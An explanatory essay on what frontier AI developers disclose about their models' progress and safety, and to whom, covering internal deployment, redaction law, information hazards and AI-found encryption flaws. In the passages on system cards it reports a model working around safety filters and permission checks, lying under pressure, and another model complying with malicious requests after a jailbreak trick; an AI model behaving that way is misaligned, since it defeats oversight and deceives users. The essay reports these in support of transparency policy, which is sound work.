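# What Advanced AI Projects Disclose About Their Progress and Safety, and to Whom

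## Who needs to know what about an advanced AI project

Frontier developers train some of the most capable AI models in existence. They include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Each developer chooses what to train, runs the tests, sees the failures and keeps the logs. Everyone else depends on what the developer publishes and what they can learn by using its products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including how developers acquire data, secure their models and test them before release.

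Much of what developers publish about safety appears in a few standard documents. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and responding to severe risks. Anthropic (2026) describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. A system card, usually published on the day a model is released or soon after, reports the model's tests, abilities and safeguards. In a periodic risk report, a developer makes its case for how much risk all its models pose, including those only its staff can use. Anthropic issues one every three to six months. The August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

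### Models at work inside the company

Releasing a model narrows the gap between what insiders and outsiders know about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that once a model is on sale, users report faults, researchers analyse it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn that the model exists when the company decides to tell them.

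Writers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts only systems available exclusively to the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models on public sale that also generate training data or run safety evaluations at the company. The wider definition seems more useful, because a model doing that kind of work can damage its successor whether or not customers can also buy it.

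How long developers use a model internally before releasing it varies widely. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic may never release "Model 2", which it disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Staff use the model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, but the company has no current plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell.

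Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half thought laboratories would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also named pressures against secrecy: the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting.

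A company's most capable model may be internal, so people who follow only product launches may not know about it. Internal models can also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to launch training runs. Because these systems help build the next generation, decisions that no outsider sees affect what the public gets later.

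### Goals, progress and safety status

Outsiders ask about an advanced AI project's goals, progress and safety status. Goals are what the developer is trying to build, by when and within what limits. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has announced the goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" (quoted in Kwon and Casper). Progress is how far the developer has got, including what its newest model can do and how much of its research its models now do. Safety status is what is known about a model's dangerous abilities, its tendency to misbehave and its safeguards, including how hard anyone has tested those safeguards.

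News of progress is a poor guide to safety. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks with Model 2, but admitted in the same report that it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Some safety failures have nothing to do with ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from the same report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations, a failure that outsiders could not have discovered from benchmark scores.

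Statements under any of these headings also differ in how far readers can rely on them. For example, "We have no plans to release Model 2" states an intention. It may be sincere, but the company could change its mind next month, and readers can check the statement only against what the company later does.

A self-reported result rests on the developer's own tests and judgement. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". An unflattering report is more believable than a flattering one, but outsiders still lack most of the evidence behind it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, had the power to request an external review of that report but had not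 done so.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*. Its reviewers used a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. They tried to mark each conclusion that rested on nonpublic evidence. This review is a much stronger basis for belief than a result no outsider has checked, but only for the section METR examined.

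### Audiences and their decisions

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should decide what to disclose by first considering who will read it. Investors allocate capital, governments make and enforce policy, civil society groups campaign for people's rights, and researchers work out how to make AI safer, so one report cannot serve them all. They write that a benchmark result that helps a researcher is unlikely to mean much to an investor or a policymaker. Both writers have a stake in this approach because Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and the nonprofit is one of Allison-Hope's clients.

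Partnership on AI's draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) includes a grid of eight document types against six audiences. It rates system cards as primary reading for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, and as less central for investors and civil society. The grid is more useful for deciding which document to write than what to put in it. Workers appear only as an example within a broad group of "stakeholders".

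*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes who should receive which information. Governments would receive everything, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive information on risks, incidents and safeguards, but developers would get it only if they contributed their own. Kolt and colleagues concede that this division is sometimes hard to maintain, because a technique for aligning a model is both a safeguard and part of how the company makes a good product.

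The table below combines these approaches and adds employees and funders.

| Audience | Decision | Goals | Progress | Safety status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Whether to use the products, which rules to support, how to prepare | What the company is trying to build, and its stated limits | Broad abilities of its best models, including unreleased ones | Overall level of risk, main safeguards, who checked them |
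| Regulators | Whether to enforce, intervene or ready a response | Planned training runs and the abilities expected from them | Detailed test results; how far models do the company's research | Full evaluations, security measures, incidents |
| Outside reviewers | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions | Commitments against which to judge conduct | Underlying results and, where needed, access to the model | Unredacted evidence, known failures, answers to questions |
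| Other developers | Whether their own models share a danger, and which safeguards to adopt | Little beyond the public account | New dangerous abilities, without the training methods | Incidents, near misses, safeguards that held or failed |
| Employees | Whether to rely on a model for a task, raise a concern, or stay | How the company means to use its models | Abilities of the models they work with | Known misbehaviour, rules of use, where to report problems |
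| Funders | Whether to invest or lend, and on what terms | Strategy and spending plans | Advances that affect revenue or competitive position | Risks that could bring liability, regulation or lost sales, and who answers for them |

The most contested question is what the public should be told. Stix and colleagues would tell the public little about internal models beyond an outline of how the company governs them, partly because they fear stoking a race. Charnock and colleagues share some of that worry, because if a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might hurry to do the same. Delaney and colleagues want detailed reporting on how far AI has automated AI research, because it could give governments and the public early warning of faster progress. The fear of a race is a stronger reason to keep confidential the exact share of computing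 power used for internal research than to hide that a model exists or how risky its maker thinks it is.

Stix and colleagues observe that even employees with access to a model may not know its dangerous abilities or what the company plans to do with it. They recommend giving these employees a system card before internal use begins.

Basing disclosure on what each audience asks for has a weakness in this field, because the audience has to know what to ask. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to exercise oversight, but only oversight could compel developers to provide it. Before August 2026, an outsider had no reason to ask about Model 2. A developer that waits for each audience to state its needs will leave out whatever no outsider has thought of. Developers should therefore disclose some facts without being asked, above all the existence of a powerful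 model in heavy internal use.

### Four disclosure levels

For years each developer decided for itself what to disclose and to whom. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive material. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In March 2023 OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach with GPT-4, letting customers use the model but omitting its size, architecture, training data and the computing power used to train it from the technical report. The company cited both competition and safety as reasons.

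The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, again allowed exceptions to disclosure for reasons of competition and safety. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that Britain had already encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. In Seoul, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and more companies joined later.

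The seventh commitment in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, makes public transparency the default. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share the fuller detail with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where it is headquartered.

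Trusted actors include governments and outside reviewers, so there are four disclosure levels: public, confidential to a government, confidential to an outside reviewer, and internal. These levels aren't strictly ordered by access, since a reviewer may read evidence that no government has requested, and a government may hold security details that a reviewer doesn't need. Anthropic redacted the public version of the Mythos Preview risk report on grounds very close to the Seoul exceptions. It gave the full text to its technical employees, promised it to some external reviewers, and committed to asking readers of the full text whether the redactions were appropriate. Asking them matters because the Seoul commitments are voluntary and the company itself judges what is disproportionate. Some disclosure has since become compulsory, notably in California, where developers must send the state regular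 summaries of risk from internal use.

The signatories also promised to assess risks, "as appropriate, before and during training", without specifying what they would tell anyone at that stage. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposed eight items. The company would give:

- the expected start and end dates of training;
- the expected amount of computation;
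- a description of the training data, including any biological sequences;
- the expected level of ability, and whether it approaches a risk threshold;
- its plan for monitoring the model during training;
- the location, ownership, energy source and capacity of the computing clusters;
- the physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures;
- the internal and external teams that will test the model, with their resources and time.

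Readers can check a project's stated dates, computation, data and expected ability against one another. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between computation, data and performance, imply that a training run of a given size should produce a model of roughly a given ability. A company that forecast a modest model from an enormous run would need to explain the mismatch. Readers can later compare the list of testers with the system card to see whether the promised testing took place.

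Belfield says clearly who should see only some of the items. Companies already name their testers in system cards, so they can name them publicly beforehand. They would tell the public only whether their security meets their commitments, but would give the government specifics, such as which of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND they have reached. If publishing full details of the clusters invited attack, companies would share them only with trusted actors, although satellite images can often reveal the power source. For dates, computation, data and expected ability, Belfield weighs the commercial cost against the public benefit (for instance, schools and job centres could prepare) but does not decide which matters more. Outsiders would want these items most, so the proposal is more useful as a checklist for governments than for settling what the public should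 see.

Belfield responds persuasively to the complaint that all this would be a burden, arguing that a company planning such a large project already has the information. Timing is the harder problem. Kwon and Casper note that companies can keep retraining internal systems and connecting them to one another with no natural checkpoint. A government notified before training would know that a model is coming, but it would need a separate report to learn what staff later connect that model to.

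## Deciding what to withhold

Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides for itself what to withhold. Some of these decisions are easy, such as leaving instructions for making a pathogen out of a system card. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls the general problem an "information hazard", meaning a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

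Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Once people know that a fission bomb is possible, for example, a capable team may work out how to build one. An attention hazard can come from facts already published, because an adversary has many ways to do harm and a prominent warning about one of them shortens the search. Cutting the details from a document removes a data hazard, but it does little about an idea hazard if the rest of the document reveals the idea.

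Secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

His typology also includes an "embarrassment hazard". Embarrassing facts harm a company, but people need them to decide whether to trust it. In practice, though, a company can nearly always describe an embarrassing fact as dangerous in some other way.

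### Five reasons for secrecy

Attackers would like to know where a company stores its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), which requests its filters miss and how its staff detect intruders. A company has good reason to keep a weakness secret until its engineers fix it, but much less reason afterward. If it still hasn't disclosed the weakness a year after the fix, it is probably protecting its reputation.

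Companies have good reason to withhold laboratory protocols, or transcripts in which a model gives working help with a weapon, because these contain dangerous knowledge. That reason is much weaker for withholding conclusions. Attention hazard is an especially easy justification to abuse, because almost any honest account of a danger draws attention to it, and a company could use it to withhold every bad test result. A company that invokes it should be able to say what an adversary would learn beyond what the company's own safety framework already reveals.

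The case for trade secrets is partly economic, since companies pay for research in the hope of profiting from exclusive use of the results. Martinez (2025) notes that developers also often license proprietary information from outside firms under non-disclosure agreements, so a full account of a model could breach a contract. These are reasons to withhold how a company built its model, but they rarely justify withholding a finding that the model misbehaves, which would not help a rival build anything. Companies also negotiate their own contracts, so one could sign a restrictive agreement with a tester and later cite it as the reason for withholding the test results.

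Privacy is a reason to withhold details about users whose conversations appear in incident logs, employees who raise concerns and people who take part in trials. Leaving out names and transcripts usually protects them. Anthropic, for example, did not need to publish contractors' conversations to admit that its biological weapons filters had not run on them. Privacy is therefore a poor reason to withhold the number of people affected by an incident, its dates or its cause.

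National security justifies secrecy when a hostile state could use the information to attack systems that people depend on. Outsiders find a claim of this kind the hardest to challenge because the evidence for it is usually secret too. Officials who make the claim may also have mixed motives. For example, the US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, and an unfixed security flaw can help it do so. Still, the claim is more believable when it comes from an official with no stake in the developer's reputation than when it comes from the developer alone.

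### Different kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions" and judged each dimension separately. Arguments about secrecy often go wrong by treating openness as a single quantity.

Bostrom was most worried about openness in science and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose that making an advanced system safe takes six months after the system is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work, but one with a month's lead may have to skip it or let a less careful rival go first. He was less worried about early openness, because the information would spread anyway before the final stages. But if a developer can still stop sharing later, its openness now isn't a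 credible promise to share the benefits.

Openness about safety techniques seemed to him "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. Developers get less objective feedback on safety than on capabilities, so they can fool themselves about it more easily, and outside criticism should help safety work most. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. It helps society prepare and lets governments see when to step in, but it may intensify a race. He generally welcomed openness about goals, plans and governance, since it favours projects whose aims many people share. An essay from the Future of Life Institute reduces the scheme to two categories, technical and strategic information, and likewise recommends judging each aspect of a project separately.

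Bostrom was writing when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest AI research at conferences, so he was mostly asking whether an already open field should become more open. His separate verdicts have held up better than that premise of openness. The proviso about safety techniques is the weak part because, as Kolt and colleagues conceded, a safeguard can also be part of the product. The category "safety technique" is therefore too broad to use for deciding whether a particular paragraph should be public.

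### A test for a single item

Four questions, taken in order, can settle most individual cases.

1. **Who could misuse the item, and what would it let them do?** If there is no plausible answer, publish it, however embarrassing it is.
2. **Do those people already know it, or will they soon?** Rivals hire each other's staff and study each other's products. Bostrom suggested that a country may be unable to keep military technology secret for more than about one generation beyond its enemy's. Secrecy about AI methods may likewise buy only time.
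3. **Who needs it for a decision, and by when?** An item that no outsider would act on costs little to withhold. One that affects whether people use a product, or whether a government intervenes, costs a lot.
4. **Would a summary, a delay or a narrower audience remove the harm?** If so, use the one that loses the least information, and withhold the item completely only if all of them fail.

Whoever makes the decision should record the reason and a date for looking at it again. Otherwise a delay easily becomes permanent.

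In one kind of biological-risk test, novices try to plan the production of a pathogen with a model's help. A would-be attacker could use the questions, the model's best answers and the list of steps where it helped most. The overall score is much less useful, although an attacker might infer from it that the model is worth trying. Determined users can find out some of this for themselves, but only if the model is on sale. Regulators need the result to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and the public needs it to judge the company. The developer should therefore publish the conclusion, the score, an outline of the method and the safeguards it added. Reviewers with biosecurity expertise should see the questions and transcripts, because they can't otherwise tell whether the test was too easy or too hard. If the test exposed a gap in the safeguards, the developer can reasonably delay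 publication for a short time while engineers close it.

Developers can publish some details of a safeguard's design and restrict others. If the makers of a filter that blocks dangerous requests disclosed how they trained it, where it sits in the system and how often it fails, other developers could use that information to protect their own users. An attacker would learn something from the description too, but would gain far more from a copy of the filter, because the attacker could try thousands of disguised requests in private until one got through. So the general method and the failure rate can be public, while the filter itself, its exact thresholds and any unrepaired bypasses go only to reviewers and to developers with the same weakness. Cryptographers trust a system after it has survived repeated attempts to break it, and a safeguard that depends on nobody knowing how it works deserves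 suspicion. But AI filters can't be published as fully as ciphers, because a good cipher stays secure when everything except the key is public, and nobody has built an AI filter with that property.

The share of computing power used internally differs from the other items because the likely misusers are rivals, who might respond by starting the race that Charnock and colleagues feared. Rivals can estimate the share from data-centre capacity and from recruits, but probably not precisely. Governments need it to see how fast AI research is speeding up, and investors may want to know how much capacity earns revenue. Publishing a range such as "between a quarter and a half" some months late would show the public the rough scale without revealing current plans to competitors. Governments should get the exact number promptly, because a warning of faster progress loses much of its value in six months.

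### California's redaction rule

California has turned part of this judgement into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They may redact these documents where "necessary to protect" their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with any federal or state law. Neither embarrassment nor privacy is on the list, so a developer that wanted to redact for privacy would have to rely on a privacy statute.

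A developer that redacts a document must keep the original for five years and describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, so blacking out a page without explanation would normally break the rule. In a useful note, the company might explain that it cut two paragraphs naming the pathogen used in a test because the name would direct attackers to a promising agent. Knowing whether the document's conclusion depends on the missing paragraphs would help readers even more, but the law does not require the company to tell them.

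Developers must explain their redactions only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception is sensible because a detailed explanation can reveal the secret, but it also lets a reluctant company be vague. The redaction clause doesn't require the developer to send the original to the state or have anyone check the cuts. Some outside reviewers already comment voluntarily on redactions they have seen, which partly makes up for this. The retained original is useful mostly after something has gone wrong, when an investigator could compare it with the published version. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, though that is a small sum for the largest developers.

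The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Unlike the redaction clause, this ban also covers statements outside the documents the law requires. A company could violate it by cutting the one failed test from a report while leaving in a sentence saying that its safeguards had performed well, even if it had a lawful ground for the redaction.

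Martinez points out that the right to redact covers only published documents. A developer filing a report with the state has no equivalent right, even if the report contains a business partner's secrets. For those reports, lawmakers relied on confidentiality instead. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they replaced a requirement to publish risk assessments of internally used models with a requirement to send the state confidential summaries. The largest piece of withholding in the law therefore involves no redaction, since the public receives no document where it could notice a gap.

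### Two discoveries about encryption

In late 2026, AI models produced two sets of results about encryption, and the models' developers handled the two sets very differently. One set concerned lattice cryptography, which protects data by relying on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards built on it, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are "post-quantum", meaning they should withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

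On November 16 Anthropic privately shared results from an internal Claude model with several cryptographers. On November 30 it published them in four papers. The same day the cryptographers, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), released *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result was a quantum attack on certain "structured" lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them efficient. The attack's running time is roughly *n* raised to the power *p*(*k*) × log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured component, *k* is the number of components and *p* is a polynomial. This grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. But the two standards fix *n* at 256 and increase *k* for more security, so the attack is not a practical way to break them. Even against their weakest versions it would take far more than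 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, many more than the best known attacks.

Publication easily passes the item-by-item test because nobody can run the attack. Someone may improve it, as the panel expects, but standards bodies and engineers need to know about the weakness to prepare. The panel advised them to choose the highest security levels, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and make each scheme easy to replace. It also urged AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt. A company might leave out these negative results because they attract little publicity, but they help people decide which encryption to trust.

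Rumours spread throughout the two-week delay, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a much older and widely used system (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) observes that a website announcing the expert panel added to the alarm, because people took the existence of a group formed to give measured advice as evidence of a catastrophe. Knodel concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. A short notice that the results did not concern RSA might have stopped the worst rumour without revealing the attack.

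Two days after the papers appeared, the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum systems. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was real and separate from Anthropic's lattice papers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The British agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels.

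Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI partly explained the mystery in a joint statement on December 5. Their researchers had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

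The case for withholding the method is strong here. The systems are in use and take years to replace, so a published attack could expose them before their owners had moved. Most organisations can also act on a summary, since the advice is to adopt post-quantum encryption whichever older algorithm is weak. The summary helps less with deciding what to replace first, or how fast. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The British agency has kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and outsiders can't tell whether the companies are being cautious or the agency is being slow.

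The announcement is itself an idea hazard, because every other laboratory now knows that capable models can find such weaknesses. Two companies did so separately within months, and they acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones. Secrecy will therefore probably allow only a limited time for repairs. The companies and the government should commit to a date for reviewing what remains secret, such as the end of the companies' own migration. They could also let some independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and say publicly whether the secrecy is justified. Experts publicly assessed the lattice results, but the public has only the companies' and officials' word about these weaknesses.

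### The case for publishing nearly everything

The AI 2040 plan, a set of policy proposals built around a future AI scenario, reverses the usual presumption. It assumes that the United States and China agree to slow AI development, in a deal each side can verify without trusting the other. Both governments would see how the large computing clusters are used, model weights would be secure even against states, and consumers would keep access to advanced models. The plan compares four ways of treating the research itself, with very rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak.

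| Proposal | Who could see the research | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; outsiders get approved, partly redacted reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send information out | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale AI research stops | Nothing new to leak |

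The planners favour total research transparency. Code, experiments, prompts and models' written reasoning would go into a database inside the data centre, and anyone could request material from it. Model weights, some training data and some technical settings would stay in a closed database that no human could read directly. To make the weights harder to steal, they would limit outgoing traffic to about one megabyte per second and make public a copy of everything that left. A terabyte would take about eleven and a half days to get out at that rate, so the limit would slow a thief, but other defences would still be needed.

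Their main argument is that publication would improve decisions. When only a company and a few officials can see the evidence, the officials depend for technical advice on employees of the company they are regulating. Publication would let academics, competitors and courts find mistakes, and would make it harder to train a hidden political loyalty into a model. It would also weaken one motive for racing. Many researchers value being able to read a model's reasoning in ordinary language, but each company has a reason to explore more efficient methods that would make the reasoning unreadable. If competitors could copy such a method immediately, a company would gain little by developing it.

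The planners concede that published algorithms would help covert projects. They also expect opposition from leading companies and much of the US government, and they worry about "safety theatre", in which a company that can't hide bad results may avoid the experiments most likely to produce them. Bostrom's objection also applies, because sharing algorithms leaves the leader less time to pause. The planners answer that governments would limit the pace for everyone. No such limit exists today, so a single company that published its algorithms now would give up its lead without the agreement that is supposed to make this safe.

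Encryption weaknesses like those found in 2026 would be a hard case even under the deal. If a model found an attack on a cipher in current use, the public could request the record of it unless it fell under the plan's exemption for a small amount of other sensitive information. Somebody would still have to decide item by item what that exemption covers.

The leak estimates are guesses by the planners, who admit that they are not security experts. If the guesses are roughly right, filtered transparency would still leak almost half of all algorithmic progress and would greatly reduce public scrutiny. That weakens the case for broad secrecy about AI research more than the case for protecting a few specific items, such as model weights or a working attack on encryption.

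## What companies tell the public

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, to everyone else. By then the company had published its safety framework, the model's system card and the August risk report. Version 5.2 followed in November under the same framework.

### One model, three documents

A table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the framework in force when Mythos 5.1 came out, lists four situations that would call for stronger protection. A model might help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, or replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. Staff might rely on a model so heavily that it could sabotage important work. Or models might automate research, above all AI research. For each situation, the table gives Anthropic's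 own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

Some of the thresholds are precise. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include AI's own contribution. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a model's effective scale (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. Although the test is understandable to outsiders, they can't run it themselves because most of the measurements come from inside the company.

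Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic keeps old versions online with the changes marked, so readers can see when a commitment changed. In May 2026 the company changed its threshold for new biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web noticed that in the August risk report Anthropic accepted that its models might give such attackers significant help, yet judged that they did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the new threshold better matched the danger it was worried about. That may be right, but readers can't tell from the marked changes whether the company acted on evidence or for convenience.

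The framework also commits Anthropic to a public roadmap of dated safety goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed in February to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic declared the goal met in October. Readers can check the date, but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

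Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is the longest of the three documents, at more than 200 pages. It reports tests of catastrophic risk, hacking, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment, the model's possible welfare, and general ability. Some results are unflattering. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Under pressure, it was less honest than recent Claude models, lying more often when a customer's instructions called for it. During internal use, Anthropic also caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

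Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. Outside researchers can repeat the public benchmarks on Fable 5.1, but they can't recompute the 0.01% figure without Anthropic's logs. Anthropic also discloses little about how it built the model, describing the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and AI-generated material. *Behold Mythos!* lists size, architecture, training data and training methods among the details Anthropic omitted about the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic does correct its cards publicly. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 in June, it added a list of corrections, including to charts labelled with the wrong model's name.

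Specialists at Anthropic draft a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and send it to the board and the Trust with the internal criticism attached. The board and the Trust must also approve it if the company's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the dangers other developers already create. The report must explain why the benefits justify the risks and where the company's practice has differed from what it previously described.

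The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the company's case into eight numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Outsiders can therefore challenge the reasoning even without the evidence. Mowshowitz reviewed each claim and objected most to the idea that Anthropic had considered enough threats. He argued that ruling out eight listed routes to catastrophe does little to rule out unlisted ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the same chapter for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication.

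Readers can also compare one report with the next. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and admitted that its first report had overlooked the unfiltered contractor platforms, which about 50,000 people could use, according to The Next Web. A company that publishes only at product launches has far fewer occasions to make such corrections.

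The August report covers models as they stood on July 15, so it does not include Mythos 5.1. Anthropic used that model's system card to explain what had changed. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, again referred readers to the August report for its "low" rating. To judge the misalignment risk of a newly released Claude model, readers must therefore combine a recent system card with an older argument about different models.

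### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorted dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI reports its findings in each model's system card. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly uses "Critical Capability Levels." When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a short model card and a separate report on the framework's tests. Both companies tied these documents to product launches.

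*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI was often more specific than Google. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of its thresholds for self-improvement is reached when a full generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Google DeepMind wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, but it covered harmful manipulation, which many other companies left out.

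Google and OpenAI have also published safety information late or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes how, in 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Google said at the time that the early release was experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI's distinction is sensible in principle, since a minor model doesn't need a 200-page report, but in both cases the company itself chose the label that excused the delay or omission.

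China's DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a safety framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study. It did publish research papers, including one on its R1 reasoning model that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. During peer review, the team added detail about the training data and the model's safety. Hardly any leading American models have been through peer review at a journal.

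DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models' weights, so outsiders can run tests that the company did not. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did so and found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested for comparison. Access to the weights was more useful for answering this question than a framework would have been. But outsiders can't learn from the weights what the company plans to build or how it uses models internally, and nobody can recall the weights if a test goes badly.

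### Scoring what companies publish

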